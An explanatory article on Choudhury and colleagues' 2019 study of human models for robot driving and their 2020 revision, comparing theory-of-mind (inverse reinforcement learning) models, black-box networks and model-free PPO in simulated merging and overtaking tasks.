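# Theory-of-mind and black-box models of people in robot planning: what Choudhury et al. found in 2019 and revised in 2020

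## How can a robot predict what a person will do?

In human–robot interaction (HRI), the branch of robotics that deals with machines working near people, a robot has to plan around people who react to what it does. For example, a self-driving car may need to merge into a lane where a human driver is approaching. The car should go now if the driver will brake to make room, but wait and merge behind if the driver will hold speed. The driver's response depends partly on how the car begins its merge.

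For a long time, autonomous cars usually treated other drivers as obstacles to avoid. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, described how such cars never got to merge onto a highway or sat stuck at four-way stops. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, report that planners now handle routine driving almost perfectly but still struggle with merges and lane changes in dense traffic, where a car has to anticipate other drivers and influence them. Merging also remains a standard test. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026), a car on an on-ramp must work out whether an approaching vehicle will yield.

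To plan such a merge, the car needs a model of the driver. Engineers can assume that the driver has certain goals and estimate how much each one matters, or they can fit a neural network to recorded driving without assuming any goals. In 2019, Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulated driving task in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*. The study became known for finding that the goal-based model does better when data are scarce, while the network matches or beats it given enough data. In May 2020, they replaced the online paper with a revision that used a different driving task, in which the network often matched the goal-based model but never beat it.

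### Predicting from goals

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the assumptions people make about how other agents decide what to do. The theory-of-mind model in the study contains one main assumption of this sort, that the driver acts to maximise a reward function, a numerical score for each combination of situation and action:

$$r_H(x_H, x_R, u_H, u_R) = \theta^\top \phi(x_H, x_R, u_H, u_R)$$

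The subscripts $H$ and $R$ stand for human and robot. Each state $x$ contains a car's position, speed and heading, and each action $u$ an acceleration and a rate of turning. The function $\phi$ turns all this into a short list of features, and $\theta$ holds one weight per feature. Choudhury and colleagues wrote the features as costs, so a driver with a high reward is one who keeps them low:

- Closeness to the other car, as a bell-shaped bump centred on that car, highest at contact and fading with distance.
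- Closeness to a lane edge, with a similar bump at each edge, which favours the middle of the lane.
- Forward progress, $-(y_{t+1} - y_t)$, so that the cost falls the further the car advances in a step.
- Control limits, $\exp(a - a_{\max}) + \exp(\omega - \omega_{\max})$, which climbs steeply when acceleration or turning passes its bound.
- Leaving the road, an exponential that grows as the car crosses either side.

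A designer writes these features by hand. Only the weights come from data, and there are so few that a small amount of driving data can be enough to estimate them, if the features are the right ones.

The method for finding the weights is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it; the inverse problem starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. A common version, which Dragan sets out, treats the driver as approximately rational:

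$$P(\mathbf{u}_H \mid x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \theta) \propto \exp\big(R_H(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H; \theta)\big)$$

Bold letters mark whole sequences of actions, $x^0$ is the starting state and $R_H$ is the sum of $r_H$ over the sequence. Sequences with more reward are exponentially more probable, but poor choices keep some probability, so one clumsy manoeuvre does not badly distort the estimate. The learner then picks the weights that make the recorded driving most probable. If a driver repeatedly gives up speed to keep a wide gap, the learner gives closeness a large weight. To collect the data, Choudhury and colleagues placed the human car near another vehicle that drove various trajectories, and logged how the human responded. They note that on real roads the same data could come from people driving around other people, with no robot present.

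With the weights in hand, the model predicts the driver's plan by solving for the best answer to whatever the robot intends to do:

$$\mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_H} R_H(x_R, x_H, \mathbf{u}_H, \mathbf{u}_R)$$

The robot has its own reward, $R_R$, and chooses the plan that scores best once the driver's answer is taken into account:

$$\mathbf{u}_R^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R} R_R\big(x_R, x_H, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R)\big)$$

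Consider a merge, with invented numbers. If the car cuts in ahead, the driver can hold speed, for 10 points of progress and a closeness penalty of 8, or brake, for 6 points of progress and a penalty of 1. If both weights are 1, holding speed scores 2 and braking scores 5, so the car predicts that the driver will brake and the merge will work. If the car stays behind instead, there is no closeness penalty, and it predicts that the driver will keep going. Lowering the weight on closeness to 0.3 is enough to change the judgement about whether to merge. If the car cuts in, holding speed now scores 7.6 and braking 5.7, so the car predicts that the driver will not give way.

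The real planner chooses among continuous actions, so it cannot list the options like this. Instead, it improves the robot's plan by following gradients, which include a term for how the driver's best response shifts when the robot's plan changes slightly. That term lets the robot influence people on purpose. The robot carries out only the first action of the plan, observes what the driver does, and plans again from the new state. The simulated human replans at every step in the same way.

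$\mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R)$ makes the large assumption that the driver responds to the robot's entire plan, including the parts the robot has not yet carried out. Choudhury and colleagues themselves say this amounts to reading the robot's mind. They took the model from *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), in which the car merged in front of a person to make them slow down, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get the other driver to go first. The optimisation produced both manoeuvres without anyone programming them.

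It is odd to assume that the driver treats the robot's plan as fixed, but Dragan gives several reasons not to model the encounter as a full game in which each side reasons about the other. Solving the full game takes too much computation. When the two rewards differ, the game has many equilibria (combinations of strategies from which neither side gains by deviating alone), and the robot has no way to know which of them the person is playing. People also probably do not make everyday decisions that way. Assuming a fixed plan avoids the regress of "I think that you think that I think". The result is a Stackelberg, or leader–follower, game, with the robot as the leader.

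This model assumes that the driver only ever accommodates the car. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues object that a real driver also tries to influence the car, and that expecting the driver to predict the car's exact future path is "hardly realistic" except over very short planning horizons. They add that the assumption can make the car too aggressive. Three of the four people who wrote the 2016 model also co-wrote this criticism. In the 2019 version, the simulated human looks only five steps ahead, which limits how much of the car's plan the human is assumed to know, and constant replanning corrects some of the error. Still, the car may begin a merge because it expects a driver to yield who never meant to.

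### Predicting from behaviour alone

The black-box model replaces the inner optimisation with a neural network, $f$:

$$\mathbf{u}_H = f(H_R, H_H, x_R, x_H, \mathbf{u}_R)$$

The network $f$ takes the recent histories of both cars ($H_R$ and $H_H$), their current states and the robot's plan, and outputs the human's plan. Choudhury and colleagues used three fully connected layers of 128 units each and trained the network to reduce the gap between its output and what the human did. Nobody on a road can observe a plan, so the recordings contain only the actions that each car executed, and training uses these in place of plans. The robot then plans almost exactly as before, maximising its own reward with $f$ in place of $\mathbf{u}_H^*$.

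The network's design doesn't encode the fact that drivers dislike collisions, so it has to learn from examples that drivers brake when a car cuts in. The theory-of-mind model has a strong inductive bias, meaning that its design restricts in advance which kinds of human behaviour it can represent. A good restriction reduces the data the model needs, but a bad one leaves it misspecified, so that no setting of its weights matches the real person and more data cannot help. The network can represent a much wider range of behaviour, which is the argument for expecting it to predict better once it has enough data.

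How long a black-box network takes to predict people well depends on where its data come from. Choudhury and colleagues first trained the network on the same recordings that inverse reinforcement learning used. These data are off-policy, meaning that the human was responding to something other than the robot's current policy. A network can predict such recordings very well and still fail in use. Once the robot plans with the network, it drives differently from the vehicles in the recordings, the human reacts to this new driving, and the network has to predict encounters unlike any in its training set. This mismatch is called covariate shift. The theory-of-mind model should suffer less from it, because a driver's dislike of near misses still applies in a manoeuvre that no one has recorded, and the optimiser can work out how that dislike would affect the driver's behaviour.

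Choudhury et al.'s second training procedure uses on-policy data. The robot acts on its current model, logs how the human responds, retrains the network on the new data and repeats the process. The training set then contains the situations that the robot's own driving creates. But someone has to share the road with the robot while its model is still bad, and they point out that this may be unsafe or may put people off the technology.

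Choudhury et al. cite a result from imitation learning, the study of how to copy an expert's behaviour from examples, to show how quickly small errors can grow. A predictor with error rate $\varepsilon$ on its test data can produce errors of order $\varepsilon T^2$ when it runs for $T$ steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that one mistake can take the learner into states the expert never visited, where it may go wrong at every remaining step. The total is quadratic because a first mistake has a chance of about $\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ steps and can lead to errors on up to $T$ further steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, isolated errors would add up to 0.1 on average, while the bound allows 10. Ross and colleagues also showed that the growth is quadratic in some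 problems. Their algorithm, DAgger, gathers new examples under the learner's current policy and retrains on everything collected so far. This reduces the growth to roughly linear in $T$ when the expert could recover quickly from a mistake. The on-policy procedure in the driving study applies the same idea to a model of another driver.

Theorists have since revised the bound in both directions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that learning from recordings alone can keep error growth linear in the number of steps for a deterministic expert, if the learner uses a logarithmic loss, applies one policy at all time steps and has the expert's true policy among its candidates. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, found that for continuous actions such as steering, errors can grow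 exponentially with the number of steps when the learned policy is smooth and deterministic, although sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid this. Driving looks more like the second case, but the exponential result assumes a learner that does not know the physics of the system, and the planner in the driving study has the cars' dynamics. Because that planner looks only five steps ahead, compounding errors within a single plan are probably a smaller problem than the robot departing from the driving the network was trained on.

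### Learning with no model of the person

A third possibility is to skip prediction. In model-free learning, the robot learns a policy, a direct mapping from situations to actions, by trial and error. Choudhury and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that repeatedly runs the current policy, estimates which changes would raise the reward and makes a small change in that direction. The robot has no model of the other driver or of how cars move, and it does not plan ahead while driving, so it has to learn the physics of its own car as well as the human's habits.

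The black-box method is model-based. It learns a model of the person and plans with it, without any assumption about goals. Choudhury et al. said this method would catch up with enough data. Readers could easily think they meant model-free learning, because of the name "black box" and because the abstract opens with the old debate between model-based and model-free learning. PPO, a model-free method, never matched the black-box method in either version of the study, even with several orders of magnitude more data.

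Reinforcement learning normally takes place in an environment with fixed rules. PPO was at a disadvantage here because the simulated human reacted to the robot's future plan, so every change to the policy also changed the environment. Choudhury et al. handled this by giving the human's optimiser access to the robot's policy. When they later removed the human's dependence on the robot's plan, PPO did about as badly.

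### Why the human was a program

Every driver in these experiments is a simulated human, a program that picks its actions by optimising a reward. Choudhury and colleagues argue that comparing the methods directly on real people is impractical because robots would have to fail repeatedly around them, which would be very expensive and somewhat dangerous. Such a comparison would also test only today's theory of mind, which psychologists may improve, and only one amount of data, although the result might depend on the amount. They took their strategy from control theory, where researchers had compared learning methods on a very simple system with a known solution, reasoning that a method that struggles there is unlikely to work in the real world.

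The simulated human is a program, so the authors know exactly how it makes decisions. In the baseline experiment, it has the same features and planning procedure that the theory-of-mind model assumes, with weights that the authors tuned until the driving looked natural. They deliberately made this test as favourable to the theory-of-mind model as possible, to measure how much a perfect theory of mind would be worth. They could then break one assumption at a time, such as by giving the human a blind spot or letting it plan one step ahead instead of five, and measure how much the robot's reward dropped. With a real driver, all these departures from the model's assumptions occur together, and nobody can tell which of them caused a bad prediction. However, the simulation can't show how large the departures are in real drivers, so the authors had to guess.

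## What did the 2019 experiments find?

In the 2019 version, the simulated human and the robot start in the same lane, with the robot behind. The robot's reward has much the same terms as the human's, but Choudhury and colleagues weighted forward progress ten times as heavily for the robot, so staying behind a slower car greatly reduces its reward.

The robot could brake and follow, or cross a lane boundary to overtake. It does best by getting the human to make room and then passing with hardly any change of course. Choudhury et al. don't suggest that real cars should drive like this. They chose the task because it seemed to require a robot that can predict its own influence on a driver, although they later doubted that the task requires this.

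Choudhury et al. varied the learning method and the number of data samples it received. For each data size, they trained the theory-of-mind model and the black-box models 30 times, then measured the reward the robot collected in 25 test environments, with starting positions from the same distribution as in training. They trained PPO, the model-free method, only once because it needed so much more data. They scored every method by the robot's reward rather than by prediction accuracy, so a model scores well if the robot drives well when planning with it.

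### When the theory of mind is exactly right

The baseline human reasons exactly as the theory-of-mind model assumes, so the model only has to learn the weights. As expected, it needed the least data and earned the highest reward. The robot kept an almost straight course, and the human moved out of the way.

The off-policy network trained on the same recordings and never learned to pass. Choudhury and colleagues attribute this to covariate shift, but say the result might change if the recordings looked more like the robot's eventual driving. If it holds, recordings of people driving around each other could be enough to train a theory-of-mind model but not a network. They found this more surprising than the theory-of-mind model's better performance.

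The on-policy network did learn to pass, and with about 100 times as much data its reward almost matched that of the theory-of-mind model. It passed less smoothly, by switching lanes, and the human moved aside less. A human driver might well prefer this, but the robot's reward did not account for courtesy. Choudhury et al. would expect a similar gap between the methods if courtesy were included.

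The on-policy network stopped short of the best reward because of the data it was trained on. Once the robot has settled on changing lanes, it collects more and more examples of a human being overtaken from the next lane, and few of a human with a car closing in from behind. The network may then predict accurately in the encounters it has seen often but not in those that would earn more reward. The planner makes this worse because it needs good predictions for all the nearby plans it tries during its search.

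The finding that PPO failed to match the black-box method comes from a single training run. This is weak evidence because PPO's results can vary a lot from run to run, but Choudhury et al. also tried two changes to its training, and neither helped. They first trained PPO on an empty road, without counting those samples, and found that it performed as badly as before once the human appeared. Mixing solo driving with shared driving, and gradually phasing out the solo part, gave similar training curves.

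Rohin Shah, reviewing the study in the Alignment Newsletter's *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*, pointed out that this comparison is uneven because only the two planning methods started with an exact model of how the cars move. Before learning from any samples, the planning robots could already make progress along the road, though they couldn't avoid the other car. So the PPO result mostly reflects the value of knowing the physics and provides little evidence about whether a robot should assume that people have goals.

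### Seven drivers who break the assumptions

Choudhury and colleagues then altered the simulated human in seven ways, each meant to resemble a mistake a designer might make about real drivers. They dropped PPO and the off-policy network, and compared the theory-of-mind model with the on-policy network. Both were trained on data from the altered human.

| Altered human | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
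| Obstructed view | Sees only cars inside a double cone with a 45° angle | Theory of mind stays ahead |
| Lane prediction | Swerves out of its lane if the robot angles slightly towards it, without knowing the robot's plan | Theory of mind stays ahead |
| Blind-spot protection | Dislikes having a car in its blind spots, a feature the model lacks | Theory of mind stays ahead |
| Bounded controls | Has half the usual limits on acceleration and turning | Theory of mind stays ahead |
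| Changed distance cost | The penalty zone around a car is longer than it is wide | Black box overtakes after about 900 samples |
| Myopic | Plans one step ahead instead of five | Black box overtakes at about 500 samples |
| Panicking | Has bounded controls, and stops dead if a car is less than two car lengths behind | Black box is far better |

The top half of the table is weaker evidence than it looks that a theory of mind can be wrong and still useful, because most of those alterations hardly affected the task. A robot passing from behind was almost never in the human's blind spot, so it made little difference whether the human could see into the blind spot or minded a car being there. The lane-prediction rule had no effect because both cars started in the same lane. Choudhury et al. say that these three humans interacted with the robot much as the original did.

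Bounded controls did change the outcome. The human couldn't get out of the way quickly, the robot spent longer close to it, and both methods earned less than before. But this alteration may barely count as a wrong assumption. The control cost contains the term $\exp(a - a_{\max})$, and halving the limit gives

$$\exp\left(a - \tfrac{a_{\max}}{2}\right) = \exp\left(\tfrac{a_{\max}}{2}\right)\exp(a - a_{\max})$$

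which is the old term multiplied by a constant. The turning term changes in the same way. If the limits enter only through this cost, inverse reinforcement learning can absorb most of the change by putting a larger weight on it, and all of it if the two limits are equal. A theory-of-mind model should cope well with a driver whom it can represent almost perfectly.

The changed distance cost is harder for the theory-of-mind model to compensate for, because changing the weight on a round penalty zone can't make the zone long. Choudhury et al. say they chose the long shape because people mind a car behind them less than one beside them, but a zone stretched along the car's length seems to imply the reverse. The theory-of-mind model did better at first, but the network overtook it after 900 samples.

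Choudhury et al. describe the myopic driver in the most detail. With no data, both robots simply drove forward and crashed into the other car. By about 250 samples, the theory-of-mind model had settled and its robot changed lanes and got past, while the robot with the network was still hitting the human's car. The network overtook the theory-of-mind model at 500 samples and levelled off at around 1,000. By 2,500 samples, its robot had learned that it didn't need a full lane change and could push the human out of the lane they shared. The theory-of-mind robot was still changing lanes, much as it had at 250. In the baseline, by contrast, the theory-of-mind robot pushed through and the network's robot changed lanes.

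This is better evidence that a wrong theory of mind can be useful than anything in the top half of the table. The model was wrong about something that mattered, yet at 250 samples it still let the robot pass instead of crashing. The myopic experiment also suggests that the number of extra samples needed without a theory of mind varies a good deal. The network levelled off after about four times as many samples as the theory-of-mind model, compared with a hundred times as many in the baseline.

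The panicking driver stopped in the road when the robot came close. The robot with the network learned to change lanes and pass the stationary car at full speed. Even with the most data, the theory-of-mind robot barely got around it. Both robots earned less reward than with the original human, because passing a stopped car requires either a lane change or a near miss.

Choudhury and colleagues conclude that there is a tipping point. Theory of mind performs better than the network while its assumptions are roughly right, falls behind the network once they are wrong enough, and does drastically worse beyond that. However, the researchers have no independent measure of how wrong an assumption is. They call the panicking driver the furthest from the theory-of-mind model, which is plausible, but its quirk was also the one this task was most likely to trigger, because the robot always starts behind.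 Had the robot started in the next lane, the lane-prediction driver might have caused more trouble and the panicking driver less. The experiments show that some wrong assumptions are harmless in this task and others are not, but they don't give a designer a way to tell in advance which kind a new assumption will be.

Choudhury and colleagues state the finding more strongly in the abstract, writing that black-box approaches "eventually dominate" given enough interaction data. In the experiments, the network overtook theory of mind for three of the eight simulated humans, counting the original, and only when it trained on-policy, on data from the same driver it would face in the test.

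### Meeting a different driver without retraining

A robot on a real road keeps meeting drivers it has never seen. To imitate this, Choudhury et al. trained the models on the original human, then tested them on the seven altered ones without retraining them. Both models did worse where the alteration was drastic, and the theory-of-mind model did better than the on-policy network in every case.

In the transfer test, the theory-of-mind model did better even with the panicking driver, for whom the network was far better when it could train on that driver's behaviour. The theory-of-mind model misrepresented the panicking driver in both tests, but in the transfer test the network did too, because it had learned another driver's habits. Choudhury et al. compare this to overfitting, since a model flexible enough to fit one driver closely is also more likely to mispredict a different one. They again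 attribute the theory-of-mind model's advantage to its resistance to covariate shift.

This complicates the advice to use a network once there is plenty of data. A large dataset helps if it covers the sort of driver the car will meet. These experiments used training data from a single driver, so they can't show how a network would transfer after training on thousands of different people, as a car company would presumably do.

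### Why more data should favour the network

Choudhury and colleagues explain their results through the trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is error from a model's assumptions, and it remains even with more data. Variance is error from fitting chance patterns in a particular sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Strong assumptions reduce variance but add bias if they are wrong.

The following numbers are invented, but they show how this produces a crossing. Suppose that the prediction errors of a structured model and a flexible one, after $n$ examples, are

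$$E_{\text{structured}} = 0.02 + \frac{3}{n}, \qquad E_{\text{flexible}} = \frac{23}{n}$$

The 0.02 is the structured model's bias. With 100 examples, the structured model's error is 0.05 and the flexible model's is 0.23. With 10,000, the bias keeps the structured model's error at about 0.02, while the flexible model's falls to 0.0023. The curves cross where $0.02 = 20/n$, at $n = 1{,}000$. Without this bias, the structured model's error would be $3/n$, which is smaller than $23/n$ for every $n$, so the curves would never cross.

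In general, with a bias of $b$, the crossing comes at $n = 20/b$. A bias of 0.002 would put it at 10,000 examples, so the structured model would still be comfortably ahead in a study that stopped at 2,500. For the four altered humans with whom theory of mind kept its lead, we therefore can't tell from the experiments whether the network would eventually have overtaken it.

The same pattern appears in much simpler problems. Ng and Jordan's *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2001) compared naive Bayes and logistic regression, two standard ways of sorting examples into classes. Naive Bayes assumes that the features of an example are independent of one another within each class, which is usually false, while logistic regression makes weaker assumptions. Naive Bayes often needs much less training data to approach its final error, but logistic regression has the lower final error.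 Naive Bayes can therefore be more accurate on small training sets and logistic regression on large ones.

Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, also give a proof for a case without bias. They studied a system whose next state is a linear function of its current state and the control input, plus noise. One method estimates the linear function and uses it to predict how well a given controller will perform in the long run. The other estimates that performance directly. As the data grow, the first method always has the smaller error, and for some systems the gap is at least proportional to the number of state variables. The first method's model has the right form, so no wrong assumption adds to its error, and the same was true of the theory-of-mind model with the baseline human.

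The bias–variance account fits the driving results fairly well, but not completely. It implies that a network with enough data should get arbitrarily close to the best reward, but in the baseline the on-policy network levelled off slightly below it. The off-policy network never learned to pass. Both failures came from which situations the data covered, and more data of the same kind might not have fixed them. The toy calculation also concerns prediction error, whereas the experiments measured reward, and a robot can earn a good reward with poor predictions if the errors don't change what it does.

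The textbook picture is also less reliable for neural networks than for simpler models. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes the classical account, in which error on new data first falls as a model becomes more flexible, then rises as it starts to fit noise. In large networks, the error often falls again once the model has more than enough parameters to fit its training data perfectly, an effect called double descent. The driving network had tens of thousands of weights and, with the myopic driver, at most 2,500 samples. The number of weights would therefore be a poor guide to how badly it overfits.

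Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, goes further, arguing that designers needn't choose between strong assumptions and flexibility. A model can be flexible enough to represent almost anything and still be biased toward simple explanations that fit the data. Wilson fitted polynomials to samples of different sizes from three curves. At every sample size, a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that grew with the order of each term did at least as well as both a quadratic and a 15th-order polynomial without the penalty.

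On this view, the crossing in the driving experiments comes partly from the two models that Choudhury et al. chose to compare. The theory-of-mind model's assumptions stayed fixed even when they failed, and nothing in the network favored explanations in which drivers avoid collisions. They hoped to build a hybrid that would rely on the theory of mind while data were scarce and depart from it as data accumulated.

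## Why did the authors redo the study in 2020, and what changed?

By May 2020, Choudhury and colleagues no longer believed that the 2019 task required a robot to predict its own influence on a driver. They wrote in the revision that if a robot starts behind a driver and accelerates to move them out of the way, random predictions are just as useful as accurate ones. The robot's best plan is to drive forward, whether it predicts that the driver will speed off, drift left or drift right. Most wrong predictions therefore still lead to the right plan, so the task is a poor test of how well a robot predicts people.

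This criticism is probably too harsh on the original experiments, because at least some wrong predictions led to bad plans. The off-policy network never learned to pass, and with no data both robots drove straight into the myopic driver's car. But the authors wanted a task in which the robot's choice depends on how it expects the driver to react, so they repeated the whole comparison on a new one.

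### Merging in front of the human

In the 2020 version, the robot starts ahead of the human, and trucks block two of the lanes. The robot has to get into the human's lane. It can merge in front, which makes the human slow down, or let the human go by and merge behind. Merging in front earns more reward, but the robot will try it only if it predicts that the human will slow down.

The authors also changed the human models the robot starts with. In 2019, a robot with no data planned as if the human acted essentially at random. In 2020, they pre-trained both models on recordings of a human driving alone, so "zero samples" now means zero samples beyond the pre-training. They also trained each model five times per data size instead of 30, and tested the robot from a harder subset of the training positions.

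With correct assumptions, the theory-of-mind model led from zero samples. This wasn't because it predicted better at that point. After pre-training, the two models made very similar predictions, but they differed in how those predictions changed when the robot's plan changed. The planner improves its plan by following the gradient

$$\frac{dR_R}{d\mathbf{u}_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R}$$

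where the last factor is the human's predicted reaction to a small change in the robot's plan. A network that has only seen a human driving alone has learned that nothing the robot does matters, so this factor is close to zero. The robot then plans around the human as if around a train on rails, and merges behind. In the theory-of-mind model, the human dislikes being close to other cars, so the factor isn't zero, and the robot can work out that the human will brake if it cuts in.

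It is odd that recordings of a lone driver should teach a model anything about avoiding other cars, and they probably didn't. For the approximately rational driver of inverse reinforcement learning, the recordings push the weight on feature $k$ in proportion to

$$\Phi_k(\text{recorded}) - \mathbb{E}_\theta[\Phi_k]$$

which is the amount of that feature in the recorded driving minus the amount that the model expects. If no other car is near, closeness is about zero in both terms, whatever its weight, and the recordings give the learner no reason to change it. The authors report only that pre-training settled on a nonzero weight, but that weight may largely reflect where the learner started.

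Choudhury et al. more or less concede that, with a different starting point and recordings in which the robot never influenced the human, the theory-of-mind model would have looked the same as the networks that failed. They add that even on-policy data might not have prevented this, and that it isn't clear how much easier a theory-of-mind model is to pre-train in general. So the lead at zero samples shows how much a robot gains from starting with the assumption that drivers avoid collisions. It doesn't show that a theory-of-mind model will learn this assumption from any data at all.

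### The exploration trap

More data improved the theory-of-mind model further, and its robot merged in front of the human, who slowed down to make room. The data were off-policy, recorded while a robot drove at constant speed near the human. The off-policy network trained on the same recordings but never learned to merge in front. A car driving steadily nearby influences a human much less than a car cutting in does. Unlike the network, the theory-of-mind model can extrapolate from the first situation to the second, because it accounts for the driver's dislike of being close to other cars.

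The authors were more surprised that the on-policy network failed too. It had almost matched the theory-of-mind model in 2019, but it didn't improve at all in the new task.

The robot's network predicted that the human would hold speed whatever the robot did, so merging in front looked like it would cause a collision. The robot waited, the human drove past, and the log gained another example of a human who held speed. Retraining on the log only strengthened the prediction. The network could be accurate about every encounter the robot actually had and still be wrong about the ones the robot avoided because of the prediction, so its prediction error did not reveal the problem.

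The old task probably didn't have this trap because the robot started behind the human and had a strong incentive to go forward. Even with a useless model, it would drive up to the human's car and collect examples of how the human reacted.

To find out whether the network could learn the reaction at all, the authors trained it on data from a robot that already planned with the true model of the human. This robot does merge in front, so its recordings contain the missing reactions. The network reached the theory-of-mind model's performance with about ten times as much data, compared with about a hundred times for the on-policy network in 2019. That may overstate the result, though, because according to the caption to the main results, the theory-of-mind robot earned the most by consistently merging in front, while the robot with this network on average still waited for the human to pass.

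Nobody could collect such data on a real road, because producing it requires the same perfect driver model that the data is meant to help learn. The authors suggest two more practical alternatives. The robot could explore by trying manoeuvres that its model advises against, which requires more data and lowers its reward in the meantime (and, outside a simulator, means cutting in on people to see what they do). Or engineers could add recordings of people merging in front of other people. The second option sounds much more attractive, and it implies that the on-policy network failed more because of its data than because it was a neural network.

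Two other results changed little. When the authors removed the limits on how hard the cars could accelerate and turn, the theory-of-mind and black-box models ranked the same. They also trained PPO, the model-free method, four times instead of once, and it again fell far short. Another reason they give is that merging requires precision, and the random noise PPO adds to its actions to explore rarely produces a clean merge.

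### The network catches up but never overtakes

The authors then tested the seven altered humans from 2019 and added an eighth, the aggressive driver, which they designed to endanger a robot using the theory-of-mind model. This driver wants to stay ahead of autonomous cars. To model this driver, they reversed the sign of the closeness cost and moved the centre of the bump in front of the robot, so that the driver is drawn to the gap the robot is trying to enter.

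To avoid the exploration trap, they trained the network, wherever possible, on data from a robot planning with the true model of the altered human. Data from a robot planning with the original human's model worked about as well. Even then, the theory-of-mind model did better at first with all eight drivers. With enough data, the network caught up for most of them but didn't overtake the theory-of-mind model for any. For a few drivers, more data did not improve the reward of the robot using the network at all.

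The panicking driver shows that the same wrong assumption can be disastrous in one task and nearly harmless in another. In 2019, the network's clearest win came with this driver. In 2020, the authors left the driver out of their plot because the results resembled those for the myopic driver and the driver with bounded controls. A robot that merges in front is not behind the driver, so the rule that makes the driver stop dead rarely takes effect, and the driver otherwise behaves like one with bounded controls.

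They also replaced their explanation of the long penalty zone, which didn't fit the zone's shape, with one that does. They now say that some people are more comfortable with a car beside them than with one in their own lane.

### How a wrong prediction can produce a better plan

Both models made imperfect predictions, but the theory-of-mind model's errors happened to make up for a weakness in the planner. The authors say this is why the network never overtook it, and they reject the obvious explanation that the network's predictions never became accurate enough.

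The planner looks only a few steps ahead. Merging in front of an aggressive driver lowers the robot's reward at first, because the driver makes room less readily than a normal one would, and raises it only later, when the robot has a clear road. With accurate predictions, the planner accounts for the early loss but not the later gain, so the robot waits. The theory-of-mind model wrongly predicts that the driver will slow down more than they do. This makes merging look good even over the next few steps, so the robot merges and gets more reward over the whole drive.

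Here is an example with invented rewards:

| | Merge in front | Wait and merge behind |
|---|---|---|
| Next few steps, as the theory-of-mind model predicts them | 6 | 4 |
| Next few steps, as they really turn out | 2 | 4 |
| Rest of the drive | 20 | 12 |
| Real total | 22 | 16 |

With accurate predictions, the planner compares 2 with 4 and waits, for a total of 16. With the theory-of-mind model, it compares 6 with 4 and merges, for a total of 22. A planner that planned over the whole drive would also merge, even with accurate predictions.

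In general, let $\Delta_{\text{near}}$ be the real advantage of merging over the next few steps, $\Delta_{\text{later}}$ its advantage over the rest of the drive, and $\Delta_{\text{error}}$ the advantage that the model wrongly adds. The robot ought to merge if

$$\Delta_{\text{near}} + \Delta_{\text{later}} > 0$$

but it actually merges if

$$\Delta_{\text{near}} + \Delta_{\text{error}} > 0$$

In the example, the first sum is $-2 + 8 = 6$ and the second is $-2 + 4 = 2$. Both are positive, so the robot correctly merges. The prediction error is a crude substitute for the part of the drive beyond the planner's horizon, and it works here only by luck. If merging improved the rest of the drive by only 1 point, the first sum would be $-1$ and the robot ought to wait, but the same wrong prediction would still make it merge. Choudhury et al. say that in other environments a theory of mind might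 combine particularly badly with a short horizon.

The 2019 account of bias and variance doesn't cover this case, because it applies to reward only if better predictions produce better plans. As the network gets more data, its $\Delta_{\text{error}}$ shrinks towards zero, and the robot's decision comes to depend only on $\Delta_{\text{near}}$, which is $-2$. So even with unlimited data, the robot waits and earns 16. The two prediction-error curves may well cross, as in the toy calculation for the 2019 results, without the reward curves ever crossing.

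Dragan, who also co-wrote the driving study, and two colleagues found a related problem with judging models of people by their prediction error. In *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022), they trained models of players in a cooperative cooking game and found that models with exactly the same prediction loss could behave in radically different ways. They conclude that it isn't obvious how to judge the quality of a human model.

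### Meeting altered drivers without retraining

In the 2020 transfer test, the theory-of-mind model no longer outperformed the black-box model with every altered driver. The authors trained both models on the original human and tested them on the altered ones. The theory-of-mind model did better with the myopic, bounded-control, panicking, aggressive and obstructed-view drivers. With the blind-spot and lane-prediction drivers, who behave much like the original in this task, both models performed as well as they had with the original.

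The theory-of-mind robot got even more reward with the three slower drivers (myopic, bounded-control and panicking) than with the human it had trained on. It kept predicting that it could merge in front, which is easier with a slow driver. The network made poor predictions for these unfamiliar drivers, and the robot using it did badly.

A robot that always merged in front, with no model of the driver, might also have done well with the three slow drivers, so this result may not show good transfer. Choudhury et al. had abandoned their first task because wrong predictions too often led to the right plan. This still happens in the new task, but it now tends to favour the theory-of-mind model, which usually errs by predicting that people will make way.

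### What the authors withdrew

| | 2019 version | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's best move | Push the human aside from behind | Merge in front of the human |
| Before the first sample | No pre-training | Both models pre-trained on a lone driver |
| On-policy network, correct assumptions | Almost matches theory of mind | Fails to improve |
| Altered drivers for whom the network overtakes | 3 of 7 | 0 of 8 |
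| Transfer to altered drivers | Theory of mind better with all | Theory of mind usually better |

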